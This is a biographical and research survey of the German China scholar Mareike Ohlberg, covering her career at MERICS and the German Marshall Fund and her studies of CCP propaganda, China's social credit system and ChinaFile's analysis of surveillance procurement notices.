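# Mareike Ohlberg: career and main publications

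## Education and posts, from Heidelberg to the German Marshall Fund

Mareike Ohlberg (Chinese name 马晓月, Ma Xiaoyue) is a German China scholar who studies how the Chinese Communist Party tries to shape opinion and politics outside China. Ohlberg is a senior fellow in the Berlin office of the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US policy institute on transatlantic affairs, and was previously an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute also in Berlin. Ohlberg and the Australian academic Clive Hamilton wrote *Hidden Hand* (2020), a book on the party's influence abroad that nearly every biographical note on Ohlberg mentions.

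The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949 without competing for office as parties elsewhere do. Its committees direct the ministries, courts, army and state media, and choose the people who run them.

The CCP uses "propaganda" (*xuanchuan*) as an ordinary administrative term. Its Central Propaganda Department, which calls itself the "Publicity Department" in English, issues instructions to newspapers, broadcasters, publishers and film studios, and provinces and cities have their own propaganda departments. The party calls its communication with audiences outside China "external propaganda" (*duiwai xuanchuan*), which includes foreign-language newspapers and television channels.

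United front work is the CCP's practice of winning over or neutralising people and groups outside the party. Its targets include private business owners, religious leaders and ethnic minorities in China, as well as Chinese communities abroad and foreigners whose goodwill is useful. The party's United Front Work Department coordinates much of the effort, often through associations and friendship societies. Their names contain no hint of the party, so their ties to it are harder to recognise than those of a Chinese state newspaper.

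### Degrees and fellowships

Ohlberg earned a BA in Chinese studies at Heidelberg University and an MA in East Asian regional studies, with a focus on modern China, at Columbia University. She then completed a doctorate in Chinese studies at Heidelberg. Her 2013 thesis is about Chinese propaganda for foreign audiences, according to *Mareike Ohlberg*, an author note on the Australian book site Better Reading.

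Ohlberg then held two postdoctoral fellowships, one at Shih-Hsin University in Taipei and the other at Harvard's Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies, where she was an An Wang fellow. The Taipei fellowship probably came first, since her German Marshall Fund staff biography is in reverse chronological order and lists Harvard before Taipei. The biography also mentions several years of living and working in "Greater China", a phrase that usually covers Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

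The official biographies omit the years of all these degrees and posts, so the dates have to be inferred from publications. Ohlberg's thesis is from 2013, and a MERICS paper of July 2016 is early evidence of her job there. If she held both fellowships between the thesis and MERICS, they fit into about three years.

### Analyst at MERICS

MERICS was still new when Ohlberg arrived. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, had set it up in Berlin on 15 November 2013. In *Getting China right* (2023), a MERICS statement for its tenth anniversary, the foundation's chairman, Wolfgang Rohe, recalls that Germany then had no institution providing academically sound and practically useful information on contemporary China. MERICS publishes research and briefs parliamentarians, ministries, companies and journalists. By 2023 it had more than 40 employees and a second office in Brussels. The political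 scientist Sebastian Heilmann was its director from the start until August 2018, including when the July 2016 paper appeared.

Stiftung Mercator is MERICS's sole shareholder and has always been its main funder. It put 33 million euros into the institute in the first ten years and has committed another 12 million for 2024 to 2028. According to *Transparency*, the institute's funding page, the foundation's share was 52.6 percent of a 2024 budget of just under 4 million euros. The German government decided that year to add 500,000 euros annually. France and Japan also support the research, and other project funders include the European Commission and British ministries. About 240,000 euros more came from 56 member organisations, 24 of them private, which get privileged access to the institute's expertise.

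Those figures describe MERICS some years after Ohlberg left. The institute says its funding has broadened since about 2018, so it probably relied more on the foundation during at least part of her time there than it does now. According to MERICS's *Governance*, the institute refuses money that would give funders control over the direction or findings of its research, and it keeps sole editorial control. These are the institute's own assurances, but outsiders can at least check who funds it in its published breakdown of income.

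At MERICS, Ohlberg worked on China's media and digital policies and the CCP's influence campaigns in Europe, according to the biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine on China. Ohlberg has continued to publish on both subjects. The best-known co-written work from the MERICS years is *Authoritarian Advance*, a report on China's political influence in Europe. It was written during that period, according to the bookseller Nextory's author note on Ohlberg.

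Work of this kind later became harder at MERICS. Beijing sanctioned the institute in the first half of 2021, and by 2023 its staff had limited access to China and to information from it. Ohlberg had probably left before the sanctions. Booksellers' author notes for the 2020 book *Hidden Hand* name GMF as her employer, though the notes could have been revised after publication.

### Senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund

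The German Marshall Fund (GMF) is chartered as an American organisation but began with a gift from West Germany. In 1970 Guido Goldman, who ran West European studies at Harvard, asked the West German government to endow the subject to mark the coming 25th anniversary of the Marshall Plan. The finance minister, Alex Möller, replied that the government would act only if the gift were much larger and created a new organisation. The Bundestag then unanimously approved 150 million Deutschmarks, and Chancellor Willy Brandt announced the fund at Harvard on 5 June 1972, according to GMF's *History*.

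GMF now has its headquarters in Washington and seven other offices, including one in Berlin. According to its *About* page, it produces policy research, makes grants, runs leadership programmes, brings officials and experts together, and has more than 140 experts and fellows. Its stated purpose is cooperation between the United States and Europe, and it treats China as a problem, or at least a question, that the two sides share.

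Its finances are much larger than those of MERICS and more mixed. The German Marshall Fund's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) put total support and revenue for 2024 at $49.7 million:

| Source of income, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investment gains | $17.0 million | 34% |
| Institutions and non-US governments | $13.6 million | 27% |
| Private contributions | $10.3 million | 21% |
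| US government | $5.6 million | 11% |
| Contracts and other items | $3.1 million | 6% |

The investment income gives GMF a financial cushion that most policy institutes lack, though the amount depends on the markets. GMF's public list of *2023 donors* includes Germany's Federal Foreign Office, Sweden's foreign ministry and Stiftung Mercator in the band from $100,000 to $999,999, so the foundation behind Ohlberg's former employer also gives to her current one. Taiwan's representative office in the United States is in the same band. That money is relevant to readers weighing GMF's work on China, but the list does not link it to any programme or author, and it is not evidence about Ohlberg's own research.

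Older biographies place Ohlberg in GMF's "Asia Program" and newer ones in its "Indo-Pacific Program" because GMF renamed the program, not because she changed jobs. The German Marshall Fund's *Indo-Pacific Program* page still carries notices from 2019 and 2021 with the old name in their headlines. Women's Media Center's *Bonnie Glaser* confirms that Glaser, an American specialist on China and Taiwan, directed the Asia Program before becoming managing director of the Indo-Pacific Program. GMF announced her appointment to the Asia Program on 30 March 2021. The new name appears in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Mareike Ohlberg*, the witness biography for Ohlberg's March 2023 testimony on Chinese influence and interference before the commission, which advises the US Congress. GMF therefore renamed the program between those dates, which helps in dating undated biographies.

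Ohlberg's research at GMF focuses on the CCP's influence and interference around the world, according to 2BS's conference biography, *Mareike Ohlberg*. This is a broader scope than that of her MERICS job, which focused on Europe. She also briefs European governments and policymakers on developments in China and often comments in the press.

Ohlberg still held the post in early 2026. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle interviewed Ohlberg as a German Marshall Fund (GMF) expert on 24 February, in *Merz makes first trip to China as German chancellor* (2026), and the GMF's *Indo-Pacific Program* page lists Ohlberg's article "Still Muddling Through" under 2 March.

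### The Stockholm China Forum

Ohlberg also leads the Stockholm China Forum, a recurring closed conference where Europeans and Americans discuss China with each other and with Chinese participants. The German Marshall Fund runs it with Sweden's foreign ministry, which also funds it. Officials, business people, journalists and academics attend, as do people the fund describes on its *Stockholm China Forum* page as "some of the top strategic thinkers from China".

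The Stockholm China Forum is older than Ohlberg's time at GMF. Sweden's foreign minister told the 31st meeting that her ministry had co-hosted the forum for 18 years, which suggests that it began around 2007 and has met a little less than twice a year (Malmer Stenergard 2025, *Speech Minister Foreign Affairs Maria Malmer Stenergard Stockholm China Forum*). *China, Europe and the United States* (Han 2009) describes the December 2008 meeting as part of an effort to build a systematic transatlantic dialogue about China's rise and its effect on the alliance, and the forum still has much the same purpose.

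The location and format have varied more. Two Chinese institutes co-sponsored the 15th meeting in Guangzhou, according to *Stockholm China Forum 15 Held in Guangzhou* (2016), a report by SIIS, one of the co-sponsors. The 23rd was held online in November 2020 because of the pandemic, and its subjects included Indo-Pacific security and the role of legislatures in China policy. The 29th was back in Stockholm in May 2024. The then foreign minister, Billstrom (2024), mentioned in his opening address, *Speech by Minister for Foreign Affairs Tobias Billstrom at the China Forum*, that Sweden's prime minister had attended a year earlier.

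Ohlberg's part in the Forum has grown. An undated biography from a Prague conference on democracy, Forum 2000's *Mareike Ohlberg*, uses the old name "Asia Program" and says that Ohlberg "co-leads" the Forum. GMF's current biography uses "Indo-Pacific Program" and says that Ohlberg "leads" the Forum. But Ohlberg does not do all the public hosting. Both Swedish ministers began by thanking "Bonnie", evidently Glaser, for the introduction.

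The role is a slightly odd fit with her research, since Ohlberg writes about how the CCP cultivates foreign elites and also leads a forum that needs Chinese participants to come and talk to such elites. The two are compatible because the Forum's hosts are Western and its purpose is open argument. Her work thus includes regular dialogue with Chinese experts as well as the study of party documents.

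### Advisory work and collaborators

Ohlberg also advises the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC), an international, cross-party group of legislators, founded in 2020, who coordinate their work on China policy. IPAC's *Dr. Mareike Ohlberg* lists her as an "Advisor" without a starting date. An earlier version of the entry, in IPAC's *Advisors*, still mentions the "Asia Program", so the connection probably dates from early 2023 or before. IPAC campaigns for particular policies, while MERICS and GMF present themselves as staying out of such campaigns, so the advisory role brings Ohlberg closer to political advocacy than either research post.

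Most of the named collaborators belong to the GMF period, beginning with Hamilton, who co-wrote *Hidden Hand*. Jessica Batke of ChinaFile investigated Chinese government purchasing with Ohlberg. ChinaFile's biography of Ohlberg lists the GMF post, but the two had already published together in *Foreign Policy* in February 2020, around the time Ohlberg changed employers. Within GMF, Ohlberg wrote with Glaser about Beijing's reaction to President Biden's democracy summit (*Foreign Policy*, December 2021) and with Andy Chen about US policy and Chinese propaganda (GMF, December 2025). *Authoritarian Advance*, also co-written, dates from the MERICS post.

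## Research based on party texts: propaganda and ideology

Ohlberg's 2013 doctoral thesis, a 2016 MERICS paper and a 2025 German journal article deal with the CCP's propaganda as a system. In the paper and the article, Ohlberg relies heavily on what party leaders tell their own officials in speeches, directives, five-year plans and party journals. Such texts can show what the leaders want and fear, but they are much poorer evidence of whether anyone outside China believes the message.

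### The thesis: external propaganda as a borrowed idea

Ohlberg's Heidelberg thesis, *Creating a favorable international public opinion environment* (2013), examines the contradiction between the party's restrictions on the media at home and its wish to influence public opinion abroad, where it has to compete in a fast-changing media market. According to the USC US-China Institute's *"External Propaganda" as a Global Concept with Chinese Characteristics* (2013), the notice for a talk at Harvard that September, Ohlberg concentrated on the ideological, historical and institutional structures behind external propaganda, and on cross-cultural influences. The talk was about why China's attempts to sway foreigners still often seemed "heavy-handed and clumsy" after it had reformed and expanded its external propaganda on a massive scale. The library catalogue dates the thesis to 2013, while Heidelberg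 University's *Items where Division is "Institut für Sinologie" and Year is 2014* lists it under 2014, probably because it went online then.

The main title is close to the party's own language. In *Decoding China's Public Diplomacy*, the media researcher David Bandurski gives the chief objective of China's external propaganda in almost the same words. Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, used a similar phrase in May 2021, when he told the Politburo that discourse power was essential to a "favorable external public opinion environment". *Centralization+*, a China Media Project report by Haime, Lu and colleagues (2026), quotes the speech.

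The subtitle calls external propaganda a "global concept", which fits Ohlberg's interest in how Chinese officials selectively adopted propaganda ideas from other countries. The borrowing goes back to the party's first years, when the Communist International helped it set up a propaganda department on the Soviet model. The party later borrowed the term "soft power" from the United States, where the political scientist Joseph Nye had coined it for a country's ability to attract others. According to Lyhne-Gold's *External Propaganda*, Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, first put the term into an official party document in 2007. Hu tied it to culture and national strength. "With Chinese characteristics" is the party's stock phrase for foreign ideas that it has adapted in this way.

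Ohlberg published "Propaganda der Kommunistischen Partei Chinas" in 2025 in APuZ, a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. She explains there that the administrative term *xuanchuan*, translated as "propaganda", has no negative connotation in Chinese. Some officials know how "propaganda" sounds in Western languages, and the Central Propaganda Department changed its English name for that reason in 1998. An English reader may still take the word in a translated party document as an admission of lying. Ohlberg also thinks "party propaganda" is more accurate than the usual "state propaganda", because the CCP has always controlled this work itself and uses it to stay in power.

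After 1949, the officials responsible for external propaganda followed a rule they called the "distinction between inside and outside". They reasoned that foreigners differ from Chinese readers, so material for foreigners has to suit their languages, habits and cultures. Keeping the two audiences apart was fairly simple while domestic radio stayed in China and foreign-language magazines went abroad. The internet mixed them, and Lyhne-Gold describes Chinese scholars arguing by the 2000s that the distinction no longer made sense.

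Even so, officials had trouble following their own rule. Li Ruihuan, once a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, warned that copying domestic methods abroad would mean "much effort, much money spent, [yet] poor results". The Beijing professor Chu Yin has described a "snare" in which messages for foreigners repeat the party's messages at home. Haime and colleagues cite both men, whose complaints partly explain the clumsiness that interested Ohlberg. Chinese officials and scholars can be quite frank about failure when they write for each other, which is a good reason to read them in the original.

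### "Boosting the Party's Voice"

By the time of the MERICS paper, Ohlberg's subject had widened from external propaganda to ideology as a whole. The central term is discourse power (*huayuquan*), which Ohlberg (2016), in *Boosting the Party's Voice*, translates as "voice" and defines as the ability to shape global discourses and norms. Countries with discourse power can decide what "democracy" or "human rights" means in an international debate, and countries without it have to respond in those terms.

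Party leaders think China lacks influence over global opinion. According to a version of history that became orthodoxy under Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong ended foreign aggression and Deng Xiaoping ended hunger, but China still suffers a "third affliction", criticism from abroad. In August 2013, Xi told propaganda officials that Western media still controlled global opinion and that China often struggled to make itself heard. He wanted them to "tell China's story well", which has since become the standard slogan for external propaganda.

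Ohlberg starts from the claim that China's party leadership sees itself in an ideological confrontation with "the West", mainly the United States. Two texts from 2013 support this claim. Document No. 9, an internal directive, listed seven ideas that officials could no longer support, including constitutional democracy, civil society and Western journalism. *Silent Contest*, a leaked military documentary, warned that foreign NGOs and other channels were turning Chinese academics and officials against the party.

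To test whether the film and the directive were just the work of fringe hardliners, Ohlberg looks at what happened next. In 2015 the party began a campaign for ideological conformity at universities. In early 2016 it announced a year-long campaign aimed at its 88 million members, and that April legislators passed a law restricting foreign NGOs. This is the method at its strongest, because actions that take substantial effort help show whether officials meant the words. Document No. 9 is widely accepted as authentic, although the party never published it. A Chinese court sentenced a journalist who worked for Deutsche Welle to seven years in prison for allegedly leaking it.

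A shortage of "voice" frightens Chinese leaders because they believe that ideological subversion played a major part in the Soviet collapse, when party officials defected almost overnight. They concluded that they needed an attractive ideology of their own to keep the loyalty of officials (cadres), then the wider elite, and eventually the whole population. The elite is a particular worry because many of its members send their children to foreign universities, where the next generation of leaders might come to prefer Western institutions. The party therefore also has to make those institutions look bad.

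Finally, Ohlberg argues that external propaganda has a domestic purpose. In Ohlberg's account, censorship had given the party only limited protection against unwelcome ideas, and its leaders did not want to depend on it for ever. They wanted an international "echo chamber", in which Chinese citizens would also hear from foreign media that China's system was the best one for China. Criticism would be answered abroad before it reached them. Klimeš (2017) also links external propaganda to domestic aims in *China's Cultural Soft Power*, a study of Xi's first term.

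One weak point is the claim that the party sees itself as the underdog. Some of this may be rhetoric, since a leader who wants more effort from officials has good reason to dwell on the enemy's strength. But China's spending suggests that it is not only rhetoric. The political scientist David Shambaugh estimated that China was putting about $10 billion a year into the soft power effort around 2008, when rich countries' development aid to media was $400 million to $500 million a year.

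Within China, Ohlberg found the party trying to build a "discourse system" through the humanities and social sciences. The five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 called for 50 to 100 "high-end think tanks", and researchers were looking for alternatives to the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, that would make China look better. Party committees, including those at universities, were introducing rules on whom to punish for ideological mistakes. Propaganda had also become slicker. *How Leaders Are Made*, a 2013 cartoon from a private producer with party backing, contrasts Xi, who trained in government for decades, with American candidates, who mainly raise money.

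Beijing was working abroad in several ways at once:

- It offered officials and journalists from developing countries seminars whose message was that Western dominance of global debate hurt them as well.
- It paid for Confucius Institutes and other academic posts and partnerships, since foreign scholars are more credible advocates than the party.
- It expanded its own media, encouraged private companies to buy foreign ones, and paid newspapers such as *The Washington Post* to carry *ChinaWatch*, a supplement edited by the state-run *China Daily*.

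Most of this is evidence of effort and reach. The state broadcaster CCTV had more than 25 million Facebook likes, which Ohlberg ranked second only to the BBC, but a like is weak evidence of agreement. Ohlberg does not claim that the campaign had persuaded foreigners, and points to several obstacles. Marxism was hard to promote after the Cold War, the appeal of one-party rule depended on economic results, and other governments were resisting "internet sovereignty", the idea that each state should control cyberspace within its borders. In China, people might reject values designed from above, and tighter controls might cause a backlash.

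Even so, Ohlberg gave the party "a good chance" of becoming a very strong global voice within ten years, provided that it moved gradually and did not try to impose thought controls abroad too quickly. Those ten years ended in July 2026, and the result looks mixed at best. Haime and colleagues report that scholars close to the leadership still find China's discourse power too small for its national strength, despite great progress in scale and technology. This is again Chinese expert opinion, and experts who want bigger budgets have a reason to complain, but opinion polls support their assessment. *中国の対外プロパガンダの国内要因* (周, 2022), a Kobe University thesis on the domestic causes of China's foreign propaganda, cites international polls that link the combative style known as "wolf warrior diplomacy" to a worse image of China. Because the party did not stay as patient as Ohlberg's forecast required,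 the forecast was never really tested.

Ohlberg's advice to Western governments was fairly restrained. She rejected proposals then under discussion to limit visas for Chinese journalists in retaliation, which would implicitly accept such controls as normal, and to set up task forces against Chinese propaganda, which could help legitimise government-funded information warfare. She preferred transparency about who funds universities and think tanks, and codes of conduct agreed in advance, for instance on what a delegation should do when China refuses one of its members a visa.

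### The 2025 article: what changed under Xi

Nine years later, Ohlberg made the same core argument in APuZ. She presents propaganda as a means of keeping the party in power. Xi provided new evidence for this in October 2023, when he linked propaganda to the party's future and fate. She also describes an effort to move the front line of a "struggle over public opinion" abroad. Discourse power is still the goal, and discrediting democracy is now a more prominent part of it.

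The largest change at home is that the party demands more of people. After 1978 it mostly left everyday life alone and concentrated on suppressing dissent. Ohlberg argues that under Xi it has gone back to trying to shape what people think, above all its own roughly 100 million members. Ohlberg calls this a return to totalitarian approaches, but says it does not compare with the early People's Republic. The main evidence is Xi's speeches, which show that the party makes this demand but not how many members have changed their minds.

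The article also corrects Ohlberg's earlier account of who runs external propaganda. In 2016 Ohlberg wrote that the Central Propaganda Department was responsible for propaganda in China and the State Council Information Office for propaganda in the rest of the world. In 2025 Ohlberg wrote that the party had dissolved its separate external propaganda office in 2014 and given the work to the Central Propaganda Department, which now uses the name "State Council Information Office" when dealing with foreigners. The source is Lulu, Jirouš and Lee (2021), *Xi's centralisation of external propaganda*. The 2016 paper was therefore two years out of date on this point when it appeared, an understandable mistake because the old name was still in use.

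People in the system also may not all want the same thing. *Changing Strategies and Mixed Agendas* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, describes external propaganda as the work of two separate bureaucracies, one for propaganda and one for foreign affairs. A speech to propaganda officials may therefore be a poor guide to what diplomats do, and phrases such as "the CCP wants" can make the party sound more united than it is.

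The party's channels have changed more than its aims. Xi has promoted merging traditional and digital media since 2014, and party outlets now use short videos, memes and foreign influencers, some of whom post cheerful films from Xinjiang, where the authorities decide who may visit. Ohlberg mentions several dozen provinces and cities with "international communication centres", which package the party's main messages for foreigners. Haime and colleagues, writing a few months later, give estimates of more than 200 such centres, 29 of them provincial, and nine overseas branches. The centres' social media accounts generally do not disclose that the state runs them.

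Ohlberg also sees the party experimenting with "Russian methods". Chinese official bodies spread several partly contradictory stories about the origin of Covid-19, and China promoted Russia's conspiracy theory about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Ohlberg still considers Russia more destabilising than China. But the party has become less patient with critics abroad than the 2016 forecast assumed. A Chinese court jailed a student for six months over tweets posted while at the University of Minnesota, and Li Ying, who posts about Chinese protests from Europe, says the authorities are tracking down his followers in China.

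A short section of the article covers artificial intelligence. Propagandists use language models to write posts and create large numbers of convincing fake accounts, and AI-generated fakes circulated widely among Taiwanese voters before the January 2024 election. Ohlberg is more interested in a slower effect, the spread of the party's narratives through Chinese language models. China's censored search engines never caught on abroad, but people outside China already use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose answers often reflect those narratives. Ohlberg attributes this to Chinese rules on training data and says that attempts to retrain the models have only partly worked. If so, the party could gain discourse power through a product that people choose because it is useful.

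Ohlberg warns against both overestimating and underestimating how effective the party is. The article says that the digital strategy is succeeding, but its evidence is that the apparatus has kept adapting its methods, which shows success in producing propaganda rather than in influencing audiences. MacroPolo (2018) had already called the apparatus opaque and its effectiveness hard to measure. By 2025 Ohlberg was drawing on leaked instructions to editors, news investigations and other researchers' work as well as party texts, so the account of what propagandists do is much better supported. Ohlberg also claims that many Europeans do not recognise CCP propaganda when they see it. This is plausible, given how many outlets hide their origin, and surveys or experiments with European readers could test it.

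## Research based on policy and purchasing documents: digital control

Between 2017 and 2020, Ohlberg published a series of studies on how China's authorities use digital technology to govern. The studies draw on government plans, regulations and, from 2020, notices of what police forces and other offices wanted to buy. Plans and purchases are closer to action than leaders' speeches, because a plan gives ministries tasks and deadlines and a purchase costs money, but neither proves that a system works.

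### The social credit system

In 2014 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to build a "social credit system" by 2020. The authorities would collect records on people and companies, then reward or punish them for their conduct. In *Central Planning, Local Experiments* (2017), Ohlberg, Ahmed and Lang asked what the government wanted from the system and how much of it existed.

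They read policy documents, official websites and reports on pilot projects to find out how much existed. To study the government's aims, they collected 48,152 news articles from the first half of 2017 and concentrated on 9,481 of them, from 200 hand-picked party-run and private outlets. They also gathered 1,723 items from social media.

The 2014 plan uses *zhengxin*, the kind of credit information a bank would want, 28 times and *chengxin*, which means integrity or moral trustworthiness, 144 times. In the smaller news sample, *zhengxin* appears about 2,600 times and *chengxin* about 6,400 times. The government clearly wanted much more than a credit bureau. Chinese journalists recommended social credit as a solution to unsafe food, counterfeit goods, corruption and a general lack of trust, often at the end of articles about other economic problems.

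By late 2017, the central government had built a fairly basic system. Much of its effort went into making departments share data. A conference of 46 party and government bodies coordinated the work, and a single 18-digit number was replacing the various numbers that departments had used for the same company. The main sanction was the blacklist. The authorities mostly blacklisted companies for breaking regulations and people for defying court orders, such as orders to repay a debt. They could then keep those people off flights and high-speed trains, bar their children from private schools, and publish their names, photographs and ID numbers.

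The local pilots were more inventive. The State Council had chosen 43 cities and districts for experiments, and some went a long way:

- Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave residents a score of up to 1,000 points and a grade from AAA to D, which affected how government offices treated them.
- Shanghai offered a voluntary app that rated users "very good", "good" or "bad", with rewards but no penalties.
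- Courts in two counties had telephone companies change the dial tone of people who ignored court orders, so that callers heard about the blacklisting and a request to urge the person to comply.

Companies also ran voluntary schemes. The best known, Sesame Credit, came from Ant Financial, a spin-off of the online retailer Alibaba, and scored users between 350 and 950, partly on their purchases and social connections. The central bank declined to license it or seven similar schemes, citing weak privacy protection, excessive data collection and conflicts of interest. Not every Chinese citizen had a score, though anyone who mistook Rongcheng or Sesame Credit for the national system would have thought so.

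No outlet in the news sample, party-run or private, fundamentally questioned the need for the system. Journalists did criticise problems that better technology or administration could solve, such as departments not sharing their records ("data islands"). Most criticism was about commercial providers. Reporters wrote that companies had too much personal data, but did not suggest that the government did.

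Ohlberg and colleagues thought the small number of social media posts showed that many citizens did not yet understand what the system was, but they acknowledged that censorship or self-censorship might also explain the silence. The sample is therefore better evidence of what the government allowed people to publish than of what people thought. In the later study *What Do Young Chinese Think About Social Credit?*, Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020) examined public opinion more directly by surveying students at three Chinese universities, with Taiwanese and German students for comparison. They concluded that the answers did not support easy claims of broad approval.

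The 2017 study predicted that social credit would "fundamentally reshape China", even if the government adopted only some of the pilots' methods nationwide. Ohlberg's description of the system became more cautious over time. *China's Digital Rise* (Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg, 2019) still stated that people and companies "are to be assigned a score", although its own table recorded no nationwide score for individuals. By March 2020, Rieger and colleagues were describing social credit as a package of many policies instead of a single system.

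That description has held up better. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (Drinhausen and Brussee 2021), a MERICS study updated in May 2022, concluded that there would be no unified score for individual behaviour and that the original plan had never included one. The authorities were concentrating on digital files that record whether people and companies obey the law. This approach is much closer to the blacklists of 2017 than to Rongcheng's points system.

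### "China's Digital Rise" and its advice to Europe

The 2019 study began as a paper for the European Commission's European Political Strategy Centre, which helps explain why it contains so much advice. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg argue that China's digital policy serves economic growth, control at home and power abroad, so European governments should not treat it only as a trade matter.

Private companies are central to this policy. The party kept foreign competitors of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent out of the Chinese market and let the three raise money on foreign stock exchanges. It also retained ways to steer technology companies, including party committees inside them and "special management shares" of 1 or 2 percent.

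The urgent case in 2019 was Huawei, a telecommunications manufacturer that was supplying equipment for more European trials of 5G mobile networks than any other company. Western intelligence agencies had little proof of spying. They worried more about data flows they might not detect in time, and about whether Huawei could refuse a request from Beijing for help. Huawei cited law firms' opinions that Chinese law did not oblige it to assist. Many experts replied that refusing would be very hard in practice, and the study reaches the same conclusion.

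Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought Europe had started this debate too late and was about to repeat the mistake with "smart cities", in which sensors and software help run traffic, waste collection and policing. Huawei had signed an agreement with the German city of Duisburg and was installing video surveillance in Belgrade for Serbia's interior ministry. In China, the same smart-city equipment is used to improve public services and extend surveillance. European governments, they wrote, had asked very few questions about the long-term risks.

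A case study on artificial intelligence assesses China's strengths. In 2017 the government announced that China would lead the world in AI by 2030. The city of Tianjin alone planned to spend 13.5 billion euros, nine times the French national fund, and China filed 30,000 AI patents in 2018, about 2.5 times as many as the United States. But China depended on foreign chips and had about 39,000 AI researchers, less than half the American number. Some Chinese experts were already warning of an "AI bubble". The case study also notes that patent counts and funding figures are limited as evidence.

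They are less careful with some other figures. In the summary, they put China's spending on quantum research at $50 billion or more, at least ten times the American level. They repeat this estimate in the relevant chapter, then give central government funding of just over 220 million euros and a provincial fund of $1.6 billion. Military and company money could account for part of the gap, but the study does not explain it, so the $50 billion estimate is a poor basis for policy.

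The outlook has four scenarios, depending on whether Europe is united or divided and whether China is cooperative or assertive. In the worst one, China and the United States leave a divided Europe behind. A united Europe does better, but unity is no guarantee of calm, since a tougher common policy could also provoke Beijing into confrontation. The authors still recommend it, and their more specific advice includes:

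- joint assessment of the security risks in 5G networks;
- access for Chinese investors to Europe's digital market only on conditions, as leverage for access to China's;
- tighter export controls, so that European companies do not help build Chinese surveillance systems;
- "red lines" and exit options for joint research projects.

They also advise European governments to look for China's weaknesses in revised policy plans and in what Chinese experts write online, which is more or less the method Ohlberg uses in her own research.

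### Collecting and reading procurement notices

With Jessica Batke of ChinaFile, Ohlberg moved from studying policy plans to studying purchasing documents. Their first joint article, "China's Biosecurity State in Xinjiang Is Powered by Western Tech", appeared in *Foreign Policy* on 19 February 2020. It is about the use of Western technology to collect DNA in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the government has interned Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a massive scale.

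The trade continued after the article appeared. Mind Matters (2021) quotes a June 2021 *New York Times* report in which Yves Moreau, a Belgian engineering professor, described finding contracts for products of the American companies Thermo Fisher and Promega on a Chinese bidding website. Moreau, who does not speak Chinese, found them just by searching Google in the evening. He said the companies should have caught this before he did.

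Batke and Ohlberg then used such documents on a much larger scale. Chinese government and party offices use a central website, the Chinese Government Procurement Network, to announce what they want to buy so that companies can bid. The law requires them to publish these records, but according to The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022), the documents are spread over pages that are hard to search, and many soon disappear. The newspaper based its own investigation on bids that ChinaFile had collected, so the archive has been useful beyond the two reports Batke and Ohlberg wrote from it.

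The larger report, *State of Surveillance* (Batke and Ohlberg 2020), covers the monitoring of public places. To find purchasing notices, Batke and Ohlberg listed terms for surveillance equipment and programmes, and terms for likely buyers, mainly police and the offices responsible for "stability". A notice had to contain a term from each list, with the buyer term in the field for the buyer's name. They then used software to try to assign each notice to a place and extract its price. The search for *Message Control*, ChinaFile's report on the monitoring of online opinion, needed only one term, in either the notice's title or the buyer's name.

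| | *State of Surveillance* | *Message Control* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2004 to May 2020 | January 2007 to August 2020 |
| All notices | 76,375 | 3,108 |
| Notices of awarded contracts | 22,061 | 1,271 |
| Notices with extra documents | about 7,000 | about 600 |

The often-cited figure of 76,000 refers to notices, not purchases. A single purchase can produce an announcement, a correction and an award, so the smaller set of awarded contracts is safer for counting purchases. The extra documents are the most useful for understanding what officials wanted. Some run to hundreds of pages, and in several hundred of the notices an office explains at length why it wanted the equipment.

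### One town's cameras

One of the fullest explanations came from Xiqiao, a town of roughly 300,000 people in the southern city of Foshan. In July 2019, its office for "comprehensive management, petitioning and stability maintenance" published a notice for a "portrait perception network". The office wanted 300 cameras compatible with facial recognition software, lights and poles for them, and rented fibre-optic cable.

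The notice bases camera placement on the premise that society consists of people interacting, and that violence, robbery and arson come from those interactions. Cameras should therefore be where people meet their needs. It lists four basic needs (food, clothing, housing and transport) and five for quality of life, including healthcare and entertainment. That put cameras at the doors of grocery shops, restaurants, kindergartens, cinemas and a martial arts gym.

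A second scheme ranked places by how easily a camera could get a clear view of a face. "Core" points were places where people queue, such as security checks. "Key" points, including hospitals and shopping centres, had wide passages and disorderly crowds, and "auxiliary" areas, such as pavements, often had no single entrance. ChinaFile worked out that the plan would give police at least nine chances to photograph a tourist's face on the way up the local mountain, and a tenth at the summit, beside a statue of the goddess Guanyin.

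According to the records, Xiqiao had made at least six purchases since 2006, with the aim of installing at least 1,400 cameras. The records show what the office asked for, how it justified the expense and how its ambitions grew, but not whether all 300 new cameras were installed or how often the software recognised anybody.

### The national picture and its gaps

Xiqiao was ahead of most places, but local authorities elsewhere commonly wanted surveillance technology too. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* puts the growth in surveillance notices from 2010 to 2019 at nearly 1,900 percent. Some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, since provinces differ in how diligently they post notices. Still, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. Spending on one national campaign, Project Sharp Eyes, came to more than 14 billion renminbi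 ($2.1 billion) in about five years. Only one awarded contract mentioned the human face in 2009, compared with about 470 in 2019.

More than 8,500 state and party bodies appear as buyers in the awarded contracts, which is one reason the surveillance system was fragmented. No database held all the country's surveillance data, and even an advanced system could lose track of a person at the county line. Officials knew this and were buying software to connect their systems. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who had earlier contributed to "China's Digital Rise", warned ChinaFile's readers not to be reassured by the disorder, because such projects take many years and can be effective long before they are complete.

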